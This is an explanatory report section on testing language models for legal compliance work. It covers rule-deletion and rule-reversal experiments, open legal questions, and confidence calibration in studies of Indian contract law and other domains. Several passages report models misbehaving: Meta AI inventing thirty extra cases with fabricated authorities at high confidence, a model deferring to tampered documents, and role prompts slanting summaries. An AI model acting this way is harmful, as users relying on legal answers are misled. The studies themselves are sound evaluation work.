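A system can be highly accurate even if the rule in its prompt has almost no effect on its verdicts. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring rule sensitivity, or how often removing, replacing or reversing the rule changes the verdict.

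The cases came from 20 fields, including data protection, money laundering, the AI Act and the policies of platforms such as Reddit. Most fields had 200 cases, half of them violations where possible. Each prompt contained a rule and a scenario, and the model had to answer whether the scenario was "Compliant" or "Non-compliant" with the rule.

The researchers then reran each case with the same scenario but a different rule field. In one version they left the field empty, and in another they inserted a rule from an unrelated domain, so that a model might have to judge a data protection case under a platform's content policy. In the last they reversed the obligation by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not", skipping rules that contained neither word.

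| Model | Verdicts changed: rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule reversed | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

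Deleting the rule changed about 5% of verdicts on average, and two of the general-purpose models were slightly more accurate without it. Llama Guard, a safety filter built for 14 fixed categories of harmful content, answered "compliant" almost every time after the researchers adapted it to this task. Its results are mainly a reason not to use such a filter for regulatory work.

The general-purpose models got 88% to 92% of cases right with no rule at all, so the scenarios must give strong hints. If a company refuses to delete its customers' data, many people would guess that it is breaking the law, and a data protection lawyer would know without opening the regulation. The models had probably also met the best-known regulations in training, and perhaps some of the enforcement material behind the answer key. In easy or familiar cases, an unchanged verdict after the rule is deleted is not a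 fault, and it is not enough to conclude that the models ignore rules.

The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, about two sentences. If the deciding clause came later, the model never received it, and deleting the opening words could make little difference to its answer. Reversing "must" does not always reverse the correct verdict, so some unchanged answers in that column may be legally right.

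All five models are open-weight and date from 2024. A stronger model might make better use of the supplied text, or it might remember the law so well that the text matters even less, and only rerunning the test would show which.

Sadhu and colleagues tried to isolate the cases in which the rule was needed by selecting, for each model, those it got right with the rule and wrong without it. This gave 94 to 187 cases per general-purpose model. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of these verdicts. This is limited reassurance, because each model had already reacted to losing the rule in its selected cases. Only six cases were on all four models' lists, so the lists reflect the models' behaviour more than any feature of the law. Reversing the obligation changed only 33% to 52% of the verdicts in this group, though this test covered just 31 to 53 cases per model.

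Rule sensitivity also depends on the material. When the researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on confidentiality agreements, altering the rule changed 31.8% of verdicts on average, compared with 8.1% in the main test, and accuracy was 78.6%. The "rule" in the confidentiality test was a statement that the contract either supported or contradicted, so the model was much less able to answer without reading both.

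Models can even follow a supplied text too readily. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5% right from memory and 97.5% with the genuine documents. When the researchers subtly altered the documents, for instance by changing dates or scope, it got 14.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading text. The text probably mattered so much more here than in the compliance cases because the questions were about the documents themselves.

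*Verdict Without the Rule* gives buyers reason to treat 90% accuracy on familiar cases as poor evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The rule matters most after an amendment or when a company's policy is stricter than the law, and a system that judges by the general look of a case will fail there first. Even with the full rule in the prompt, asking models to quote the relevant clause before answering had no significant effect on four of them and lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points on the cases where rule changes had made no difference.

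A model may name the right legal provision without basing its verdict on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested six open-weight models on European human rights cases, asking for a verdict and its legal basis. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, which raises the right to private life (Article 8) but not obviously the ban on torture (Article 3). The models named the right article in 80% to 100% of their answers, but they changed only 31% to 59% of their verdicts when asked about Article 3 instead of Article 8 on the same facts. Some of the unchanged verdicts were surely legitimate, since the same facts can breach both articles or neither. The test also used only 30 cases per model.

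A correct outcome can hide faulty legal reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored 40% from memory on recently amended German rules, but Prior and colleagues found its legal reasoning right in none of the cases. Many of the questions had two possible outcomes, so a coin toss would have done at least as well.

### Changing the rule to test an answer

Anyone can use the same method on a single question, without special software. In the earlier bankruptcy case, the debtor's general-purpose exemption depends on a cross-reference to her home exemption. A user can test whether a model applies that cross-reference by lowering the home exemption in the supplied text from $31,575 to $25,575 and asking again. Her $20,000 of home equity is still fully protected, but the unused part of the exemption shrinks by $6,000, so the amount creditors can reach should rise by $6,000.

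| How the model reads the rule | Creditors can reach, real text | Creditors can reach, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | $2,725 | $8,725 |
| Misses the cross-reference | $14,300 | $14,300 |
| Adds the full $15,800 whatever the home uses | $0 | $0 |
| Uses the old amounts from memory | $22,800 | $22,800 |

All three misreadings give the same answer twice, so a user who doesn't know the correct amount can still see that something is wrong if they know that the home exemption should matter.

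The procedure is short:

1. Give the model the complete relevant text and ask the question.
2. Change one threshold, date or exception in the text so that the correct answer must change. To test a cross-reference, make the change in the provision it points to.
3. Ask the same question in a new conversation, so that the model cannot copy its earlier answer. Describe the altered text as a draft amendment and tell the model to apply it as written. Otherwise it may treat the change as a typing error.
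4. Make a change that should not matter, such as rewording a sentence or altering an unrelated amount, and check that the answer stays the same.
5. Run each version several times.

The last two steps matter because verdicts also change for no legal reason, so one changed answer could be noise. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts.

The same test works for exceptions. Suppose a model concludes that the gas contractor needs no impact assessment for its valve controller. A reader can delete the exception for Annex III point 2 from Article 27(1) and ask again. The model should now conclude that an assessment is required, because the contractor is a private company that provides a public service. If it still answers no, its original conclusion probably rested on something else, such as the mistaken premise that private companies are exempt.

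Changing a fact while keeping the law the same can also help detect a misreading. In *JPO* (2026), legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. A small model's answer moved in the legally expected direction in 43% of cases before any legal training and 83% after training designed to improve its legal reasoning.

Testing whether a model follows a rule requires changing the rule, not only the facts of the case. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes training a small model on pairs of situations that differed in one condition. The share of pairs in which the model got both situations right rose from 30% to 98.7%. The paper still does not call this rule-following, because the model might have learned a pattern for that type of case. It treats changing only the stated rule as the decisive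 test.

If the answer does not change, the explanation is worth reading before rejecting the answer, because it may include a useful warning that the supplied amount differs from current law. If the answer changes, the test shows only that the model used that clause. The model may still have misread another clause, and changing the supplied text cannot reveal a provision missing from it.

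## When the law itself does not settle the answer

The checks described so far assume that the law has a definite answer. Some questions do not have one yet, and a careful lawyer would say so.

### Clear, settled and open questions

The text of a rule may be clear, like the $5,025 limit on a car in bankruptcy. If the text is unclear, a court or agency with authority over the case may have settled what it means. Otherwise, the question is open, and competent lawyers can defend more than one answer. Whether a question is open can also depend on the place and the year.

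In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber pointed a gun at a shop cashier, took the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching anyone. The federal sentencing guidelines recommended a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody. All three judges thought the ordinary meaning of those words did not cover the case, but they upheld the increase because their court's earlier decisions bound them. At least five other federal appeals courts required more than a pointed gun, while four read the words as broadly as the Eleventh Circuit did. The U.S. Sentencing Commission resolved the conflict in 2025 by limiting the increase to cases in which a victim's "freedom of movement was restricted through physical contact or confinement".

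| Court and date | What governs | Did the robber physically restrain the cashier? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit, 2024 | Its own precedent | Yes |
| Second Circuit, 2024 | Its own precedent | No |
| Third Circuit, 2024 | A test of five factors, which point both ways here | Open |
| Any circuit, under the 2025 amendment | Clear text | Almost certainly no |

In 2024, a model given only the guideline could have interpreted its wording as all three judges did and still been wrong about the result in their court.

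In the gas contractor's case, it is also unsettled whether point 2 of Annex III covers an operator that no member state has designated as a critical entity. Suppose the contractor has no such designation and a model answers, "Your valve controller is not high-risk." The answer misstates the current law because it presents a disputed reading as settled, even though that reading matches the European Commission's draft guidelines and a court may one day agree with it. The contractor would see no reason to ask the authority, set money aside or keep documentation in case a court disagrees.

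*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes "ambiguity collapse", in which a model selects one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. Its examples include an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", after a law prohibited such books. Officials also settle ambiguous terms, but they usually have to give reasons, and others can appeal. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often ambiguity collapse occurs.

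### Asking the same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built a test from 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would not recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models who should win each case, repeating the question 20 times with identical text. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

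| Model | Cases in which the winner changed | Agreement with the real court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The remaining randomness may come from the way providers spread calculations over many machines. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair gave the arguments different weight. In one commercial speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no.

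Asking a model the same question repeatedly can therefore reveal that the question is open, but consistent answers do not show that the law has settled it. Judges had disagreed about all 500 cases, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner 20 times out of 20 in 89% of them. Its choices matched the court's only slightly more often than a coin toss would have. The models also agreed with one another in 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than with the courts, perhaps because they had similar training or because the summaries favoured one side. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but that would not make the law more settled.

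### What tilts an answer

A model's view of a hard case also depends on how well each side argues. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each judge received arguments from two different advocates, assigned to the sides at random, so a judge that decided purely on the merits would have favoured each advocate about half the time.

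The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. For large commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was about 60% to 63%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%. Some of this advantage is proper, since a judge should respond to a better argument. But the advantage was almost as large when every advocate had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as substance. A company that pastes in its own lawyer's polished memo next to a two-line summary of the regulator's position has probably biased the answer in its own favor.

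Telling the model whom it works for has a similar effect. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had models summarise court decisions in roles such as judge, prosecutor or attorney. The summaries tended to include the facts and reasoning that suited the role, even when the prompt asked for balance. The slant is hard to notice because each sentence can be accurate. In the gas case, a summary written "as counsel for the contractor" might describe the Commission's draft at length without mentioning that it does not bind the courts.

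### Models as evidence of ordinary meaning

American judges often interpret a text by its ordinary meaning, as an ordinary speaker would understand it. In the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a landscaper was sued over an accident involving a ground-level trampoline he had installed in a client's garden. His insurer refused to defend him, arguing that the accident did not arise from "landscaping". The court ruled on the case without deciding that point, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's commentary *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes Modest Proposal*. But one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, had spent hours on it and had a clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" means.

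In a separate opinion, Newsom suggested that models might supply "additional datapoints" to use alongside dictionaries and established rules of interpretation, as quoted in AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*. He argued mainly that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads. He returned to the idea in *Deleon* because no dictionary he knew of defined the whole phrase "physically restrained". ChatGPT and Claude both described physical force or devices. Claude's wording changed when he repeated the question, which at first alarmed him. According to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, he concluded after further trials that the answers consistently required tangible force and that small variations reflect how people really talk.

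*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested Newsom's argument on 138 insurance disputes. More than 1,300 people had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, about 30 per dispute. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, from "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" to versions asking whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

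That result probably overstates the instability an ordinary user would see. Double negatives confuse people too, and many of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose such models because Newsom's argument depends on the amount of text used in training. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes.

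GPT-4 also came closest to people's judgments. With the plainest wording, its probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, using the cut-off that best fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

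A follow-up by Petersen and others, which Purushothama and colleagues cite, found that GPT-5 gave fairly consistent answers across different wordings when it reasoned first, but those answers still did not track people's judgments well. Better models may therefore answer more consistently without becoming good evidence of what ordinary people think.

Some scholars are more optimistic. Hoffman and Arbel argue that models only need to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. Martínez compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on disputed words from real cases. The model agreed with the lay majority on 78% of items, which Martínez considers at least as good as the courts' record. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that errs about a fifth of the time and does not reliably indicate when it is wrong.

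Other critics worry about manipulation. Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that models were highly sensitive to wording. Waldon and others made small edits to Newsom's own questions and got the opposite conclusions. A party to a lawsuit could do the same. They also suspect that models mostly repeat what people write about words, in dictionaries and online forums, and reflect little of how people use them. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) opposes widespread adoption for now, but expects the practice to spread and recommends safeguards. The debate was still active in August 2026, when *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Sandgrund, 2026) examined whether courts can use models to interpret insurance policies.

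Much of the disagreement depends on what the models are compared with. A model looks poor next to a survey of ordinary speakers, but perhaps not next to one judge with a dictionary. For anyone applying a regulation, ordinary meaning is only part of the answer. In *Deleon*, the robber received the longer sentence even though the models and the judges agreed on what the words meant.

### When the experts disagree

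The AI Act has little case law, so a test of compliance with it has to rely on expert judgment. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and gas delivery. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act. Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

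The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The experts gave one excerpt on risk management in credit scoring scores of 1, 5 and 5. They rarely used the option to mark an excerpt as difficult, so their own sense of difficulty did little to predict disagreement.

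Some of this disagreement reflects how strict individual experts were rather than unsettled law. One was consistently strict and another consistently lenient, and removing both raised the alpha to 0.786. The remaining disagreement may come from vague requirements, thin documentation or mistakes.

Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the experts' median. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts and matched it exactly on 60%. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the median expert did, which is worrying if the model is used to check compliance. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but also lowered its agreement with the experts. These results date from September 2025, before courts had interpreted the Act and before its technical standards were ready.

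Expert disagreement limits the accuracy a test can meaningfully measure. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and experts all agree on 70 of them and split two to one on the other 30. If one randomly chosen expert writes the answer key, it will contain the minority view on about 10 questions, and a model that always gives the majority view will score about 90%. Using the majority answer of three random experts raises that only to about 92%. A model that scored 98% would be lucky or would have learned the tendencies of whoever wrote the key. If the key also gives no credit for "not necessarily", a model that answers the 70 agreed questions correctly and correctly identifies the other 30 as open will score 70%.

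Judging a model by its agreement with a panel also favours whichever reading is more common. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners (2026)* had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the grading regulations were silent, one examiner read them differently from the other two, but coherently. 22 of the models gave scores in or near the majority's range, and only one came close to the minority's. Asking several models may therefore miss a disagreement that would show up among three people.

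### A procedure for open questions

The steps below take perhaps an hour, which is reasonable when much depends on the answer.

1. Ask whether a court or agency has decided the point, for which jurisdiction and on what date. Look up the decision. If it binds the people who will decide the case, the question is settled there, even if the text seems to point the other way.
2. In separate conversations, ask for the best argument on each side and the provisions that it relies on. Check those provisions. If one side has no argument left after the check, the text is probably clear.
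3. Give the model both arguments at similar length, without assigning it a role or mentioning which side you are on, and ask which is stronger. Then reverse their order and ask again.
4. Vary the wording. For example, ask "Is this system high-risk?" and then "Does this system fall outside the high-risk category?" Avoid double negatives.
5. Repeat each version in a new conversation, and use a second model if possible. A model that favours one side 70% of the time will give five identical answers in a row about once in six attempts, but ten in a row only about once in 35.
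6. If the answers split, record the question as open, with both readings, the support for each and the date.

Even when the answers agree, the question may still be open. The model may have a fixed preference, or it may not be using the rule at all, since Sadhu and colleagues found that verdicts often stayed the same after the rule was deleted. Without clear text or a binding decision, the record should state that the models agreed and that no authority has confirmed their reading. A percentage from the model does not replace that confirmation.

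For the gas contractor, the entry might read, "This question was still open in December 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines limit point 2 to designated critical entities, but the text of the law does not. The search found no court ruling." The contractor can then decide whether to prepare for the high-risk duties anyway, and knows to check again when the Commission publishes its final guidelines.

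## Whether the model's stated confidence can be relied on

A model produces "I am 90% sure" the same way it produces the rest of its answer. The only way to find out whether the number is reliable is to collect many such statements and check how often the answers are correct. Most such tests in 2025 and 2026 used general questions, but a few used legal ones.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Suppose a company asks an assistant 100 questions with known answers and has it state its confidence in each answer. The results in this table are invented.

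| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.20 × 5 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 15 = 11.5 points, usually written as 0.115. A perfectly calibrated assistant would score 0. Real confidence figures vary more than these, so researchers first sort them into bands, often ten, and the ECE depends partly on where they set the boundaries.

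The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, without bands. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 95% adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total for all 100 answers is 20.725, so the Brier score is about 0.207. Lower scores are better. The ten wrong answers at 95% account for more than two-fifths of the total because squaring gives confident errors much more weight.

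### Calibration and sorting

Suppose a second assistant gives 72% confidence for each of the 100 answers and also gets 72 right. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.202, so it beats the first assistant on both measures. But its scores don't help a lawyer decide which answers to check, because they are all the same. A third assistant gives 99% confidence for every right answer and 97% for every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a lawyer who checked every answer below 98% would find every error.

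The usual measure of this ability to sort is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first assistant scores 0.62, the second scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the third scores 1.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider calibration more useful than ranking once a system is in use. That seems right for someone who has to decide whether 90% confidence in a single answer is good enough. An office with a fixed number of review hours mainly needs good ranking, since it can check the answers with the lowest scores. Neither property is easy to look up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

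### Sixty cases of Indian contract law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three assistants in the form that people in India use: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 on its website, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. They wrote 60 short contract law cases based on the facts of decided cases, removing names, dates and places to make the cases harder to recognise. Fifty covered established doctrine, such as whether silence counts as accepting an offer. The other ten covered specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. Judges used to have discretion over whether to grant it, but a 2018 amendment made it the normal remedy.

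Each assistant was prompted to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court justice and to give a definitive verdict, the statute behind it, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The "high-confidence error rate" was the number of wrong verdicts with a confidence score of 9 or 10, divided by 60.

| Assistant | Correct | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Average confidence |
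|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |

Meta AI gave all of its wrong verdicts a confidence score of 9 or 10, so a low score never flagged an error. ChatGPT's low rate of high-confidence errors is mostly due to its accuracy, since its average confidence was the highest of the three. Each model's rate is a share of all 60 cases, so it can understate how often an answer scored 9 or 10 is wrong. For Meta AI, at least 31.7% of those answers were wrong, and more if it gave some of its correct answers a lower score.

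The assistants did worst on the amended law. ChatGPT got seven of ten cases right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. In one case, a seller breaks a contract and the buyer, without giving notice, hires someone else to do the job and sues the seller for the cost. The amended statute requires at least 30 days' written notice, so the buyer loses. Perplexity invented a seven-day period. Another case turned on whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the question unsettled. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave its answer a confidence of 10.

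Meta AI also continued past the last case and made up 30 more, each with a verdict, an invented authority and a high confidence score.

The study used only 60 cases, so Meta AI's rate could be off by about 12 points either way through chance alone. The researchers acknowledge that telling the systems to act as a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict may have raised their confidence scores. Those scores ran from 1 to 10 and were not probabilities, so the test did not measure calibration in the strict sense. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweighed the newer statute, which is plausible, but they could not inspect the systems to test this. Meta AI also got 14 of the 50 established cases wrong, so outdated law explains only part of its errors.

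The paper's full title also raises the question of whether students know when legal AI is wrong, but the study doesn't answer it because the students did not judge any of the assistants' answers. The 380 law undergraduates filled in a form about their own habits, and 300 of them had come across an invented citation at least once. Those who had come across several rated how often they check citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. The researchers suggest that a bad experience makes students more careful, but it is just as likely that students who check more find more invented citations. Of all the students, 52.6% said they checked AI output only "sometimes", and 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The study used a convenience sample, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

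### Hard questions and newer models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the easy sets, but the models were overconfident on the admission-test problems, where they got 58.6% right.

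The researchers also built a test that varies only the difficulty. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the real probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but not by enough. If the same holds in law, stated confidence will be most inflated on questions with long chains of cross-references, where users most need a warning.

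Reasoning models did much better on the life-table test, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. This result may not carry over to regulations, because a model can work out the chance of dying at a certain age from population statistics but has no similar table for the chance that it has misread Article 27 of the AI Act. All 11 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

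Results for later models are mixed. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, none of them about law, to 15 models. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. Newer models did not always do better. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

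The most recent legal evidence comes from a pilot by Demir, who asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence on 1,000 questions about what a cited case decided. When the correct holding was missing from the options, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence still removed many of the wrong picks, so the scores were of some use for sorting answers even though they were poorly calibrated. Demir notes that finding such a cut-off requires questions with known answers. Stronger models than GPT-6 Luna may do better.

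Most users judge an answer by its tone and never ask for a numerical confidence rating. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how decisive models' written reasoning sounds with signs of confidence inside the models. QwQ-32B solved 87% of a set of competition maths problems but only 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.75 to 0.55, and a measure of confidence taken from its internal states fell from 0.89 to 0.82. Prompts that had helped ordinary models match their wording to their internal confidence mostly failed with these reasoning models.

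### Other signals of doubt

A user can look for doubt in other places, each with its own costs and blind spots.

| Signal | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One more line in the prompt | Errors the model shows no doubt about, especially on hard questions |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The price of one answer times the number of runs | Any misreading that recurs in every run |
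| Agreement among different models | One more call per model, which can be very cheap | Misreadings that the models have in common |
| Token probabilities | No extra calls, but some providers don't reveal them | Errors in fluent, predictable text |
| Internal activations | Access to the model's internals and thousands of cases with known answers | Probably errors unlike those in the training cases |

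**Repeated answers.** When a model gives different answers to the same question, the differences can reveal an open legal question or a faulty tax program, but identical answers are weak evidence that the model is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected by asking models each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, was wrong on 28% of the questions where it was equally consistent. Both models are old and lack the long built-in reasoning of current ones.

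Built-in reasoning may make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. He collected eight answers to each question and measured how often two wrong answers matched. On one ten-option exam, reasoning raised this rate from 59% to 77% in the larger version of the model, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons he made. Reasoning also reduced errors, so majority voting remained about as useful overall, but the remaining errors were harder to find by repeating the question. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues that tested a detector of differences in meaning among 15 answers. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46, worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated every time.

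In regulatory work, such errors often occur because every run receives the same text. If the prompt for the bankruptcy case contains the dollar amounts printed in the U.S. Code, without the 2025 adjustment, twenty runs may all conclude that creditors can reach $22,800, when the right figure is $2,725. Because the answers would agree, repeating the question would only make the wrong amount look more certain.

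Using several models is a limited check, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 four-option questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with about a third if their errors were random. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the shared errors may come from flaws in the test, since a few questions relied on a document the models never received or on disputed doctrine. The vote also included several weak models, which may have lowered its score.

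*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, so a second model used to check an interpretation should come from a different developer. It also found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

A second model is more useful for flagging a doubtful answer than for choosing the right one. The one that halved the wrong citations in Demir's test was a "decision model", a type introduced in September 2026. Decision models write no text and return a probability for each option they are given. The four that Demir tested cost between one and six cents per 1,000 questions, and their AUROC for recognising that no option was right ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. The two in the pilot had an ECE of 0.07 and 0.08, compared with 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence on the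 same questions. The most cautious one tested, Jev, still picked a wrong holding in 30% of the cases where none was right, and rejected the correct holding in 26% of the cases where there was one. Decision models suit closed questions, such as whether a passage supports a claim, but cannot draft an answer to "What do we have to do?"

A firm that cannot send client documents to an outside service could train its own checker. Demir trained a small downloadable model on Jev's probabilities in 90 minutes on one workstation. The small model behaved much like Jev, including in its mistakes.

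Some providers let users see the probabilities from which a model selects each token. These measure how predictable the text was, not whether the law supports it. An outdated threshold that appears in thousands of documents can be highly predictable. Michael and colleagues point out that if a reasoning model has already written "therefore the answer is C", the probability of "C" on the final line will be high whatever the quality of the reasoning. Althoubi found that with Qwen3's reasoning switched off, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, but in the smaller version with reasoning on, they were more likely to be wrong.

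In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) trained small detectors to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. The detectors used the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing the answer. In one task, the models predicted whether India's Supreme Court had accepted or rejected an appeal. Llama 3.1 8B alone got 54.8% right. When the best detector for this model withheld doubtful answers, accuracy on the remaining answers rose to 84.5%, but the system answered only 43% of the cases and withheld about a third of the correct answers.

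The detector may have learned to predict the court's decisions more than to recognise uncertainty in the model. The researchers trained it on several thousand decided cases. In a yes/no task, knowing that the model is wrong is the same as knowing the right answer. Reversing every answer the detector flagged gave 74.9% accuracy on all the cases, far better than the model itself. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work on a new regulation with no decided cases. Users of ChatGPT or Claude cannot try it because they have no access to the activations.

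### What flagging leaves behind

In a hypothetical case, an agency's assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong. The agency uses a fairly good confidence signal to flag the 200 most doubtful answers for a person to review, and these contain 50 of the errors.

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Not reviewed | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

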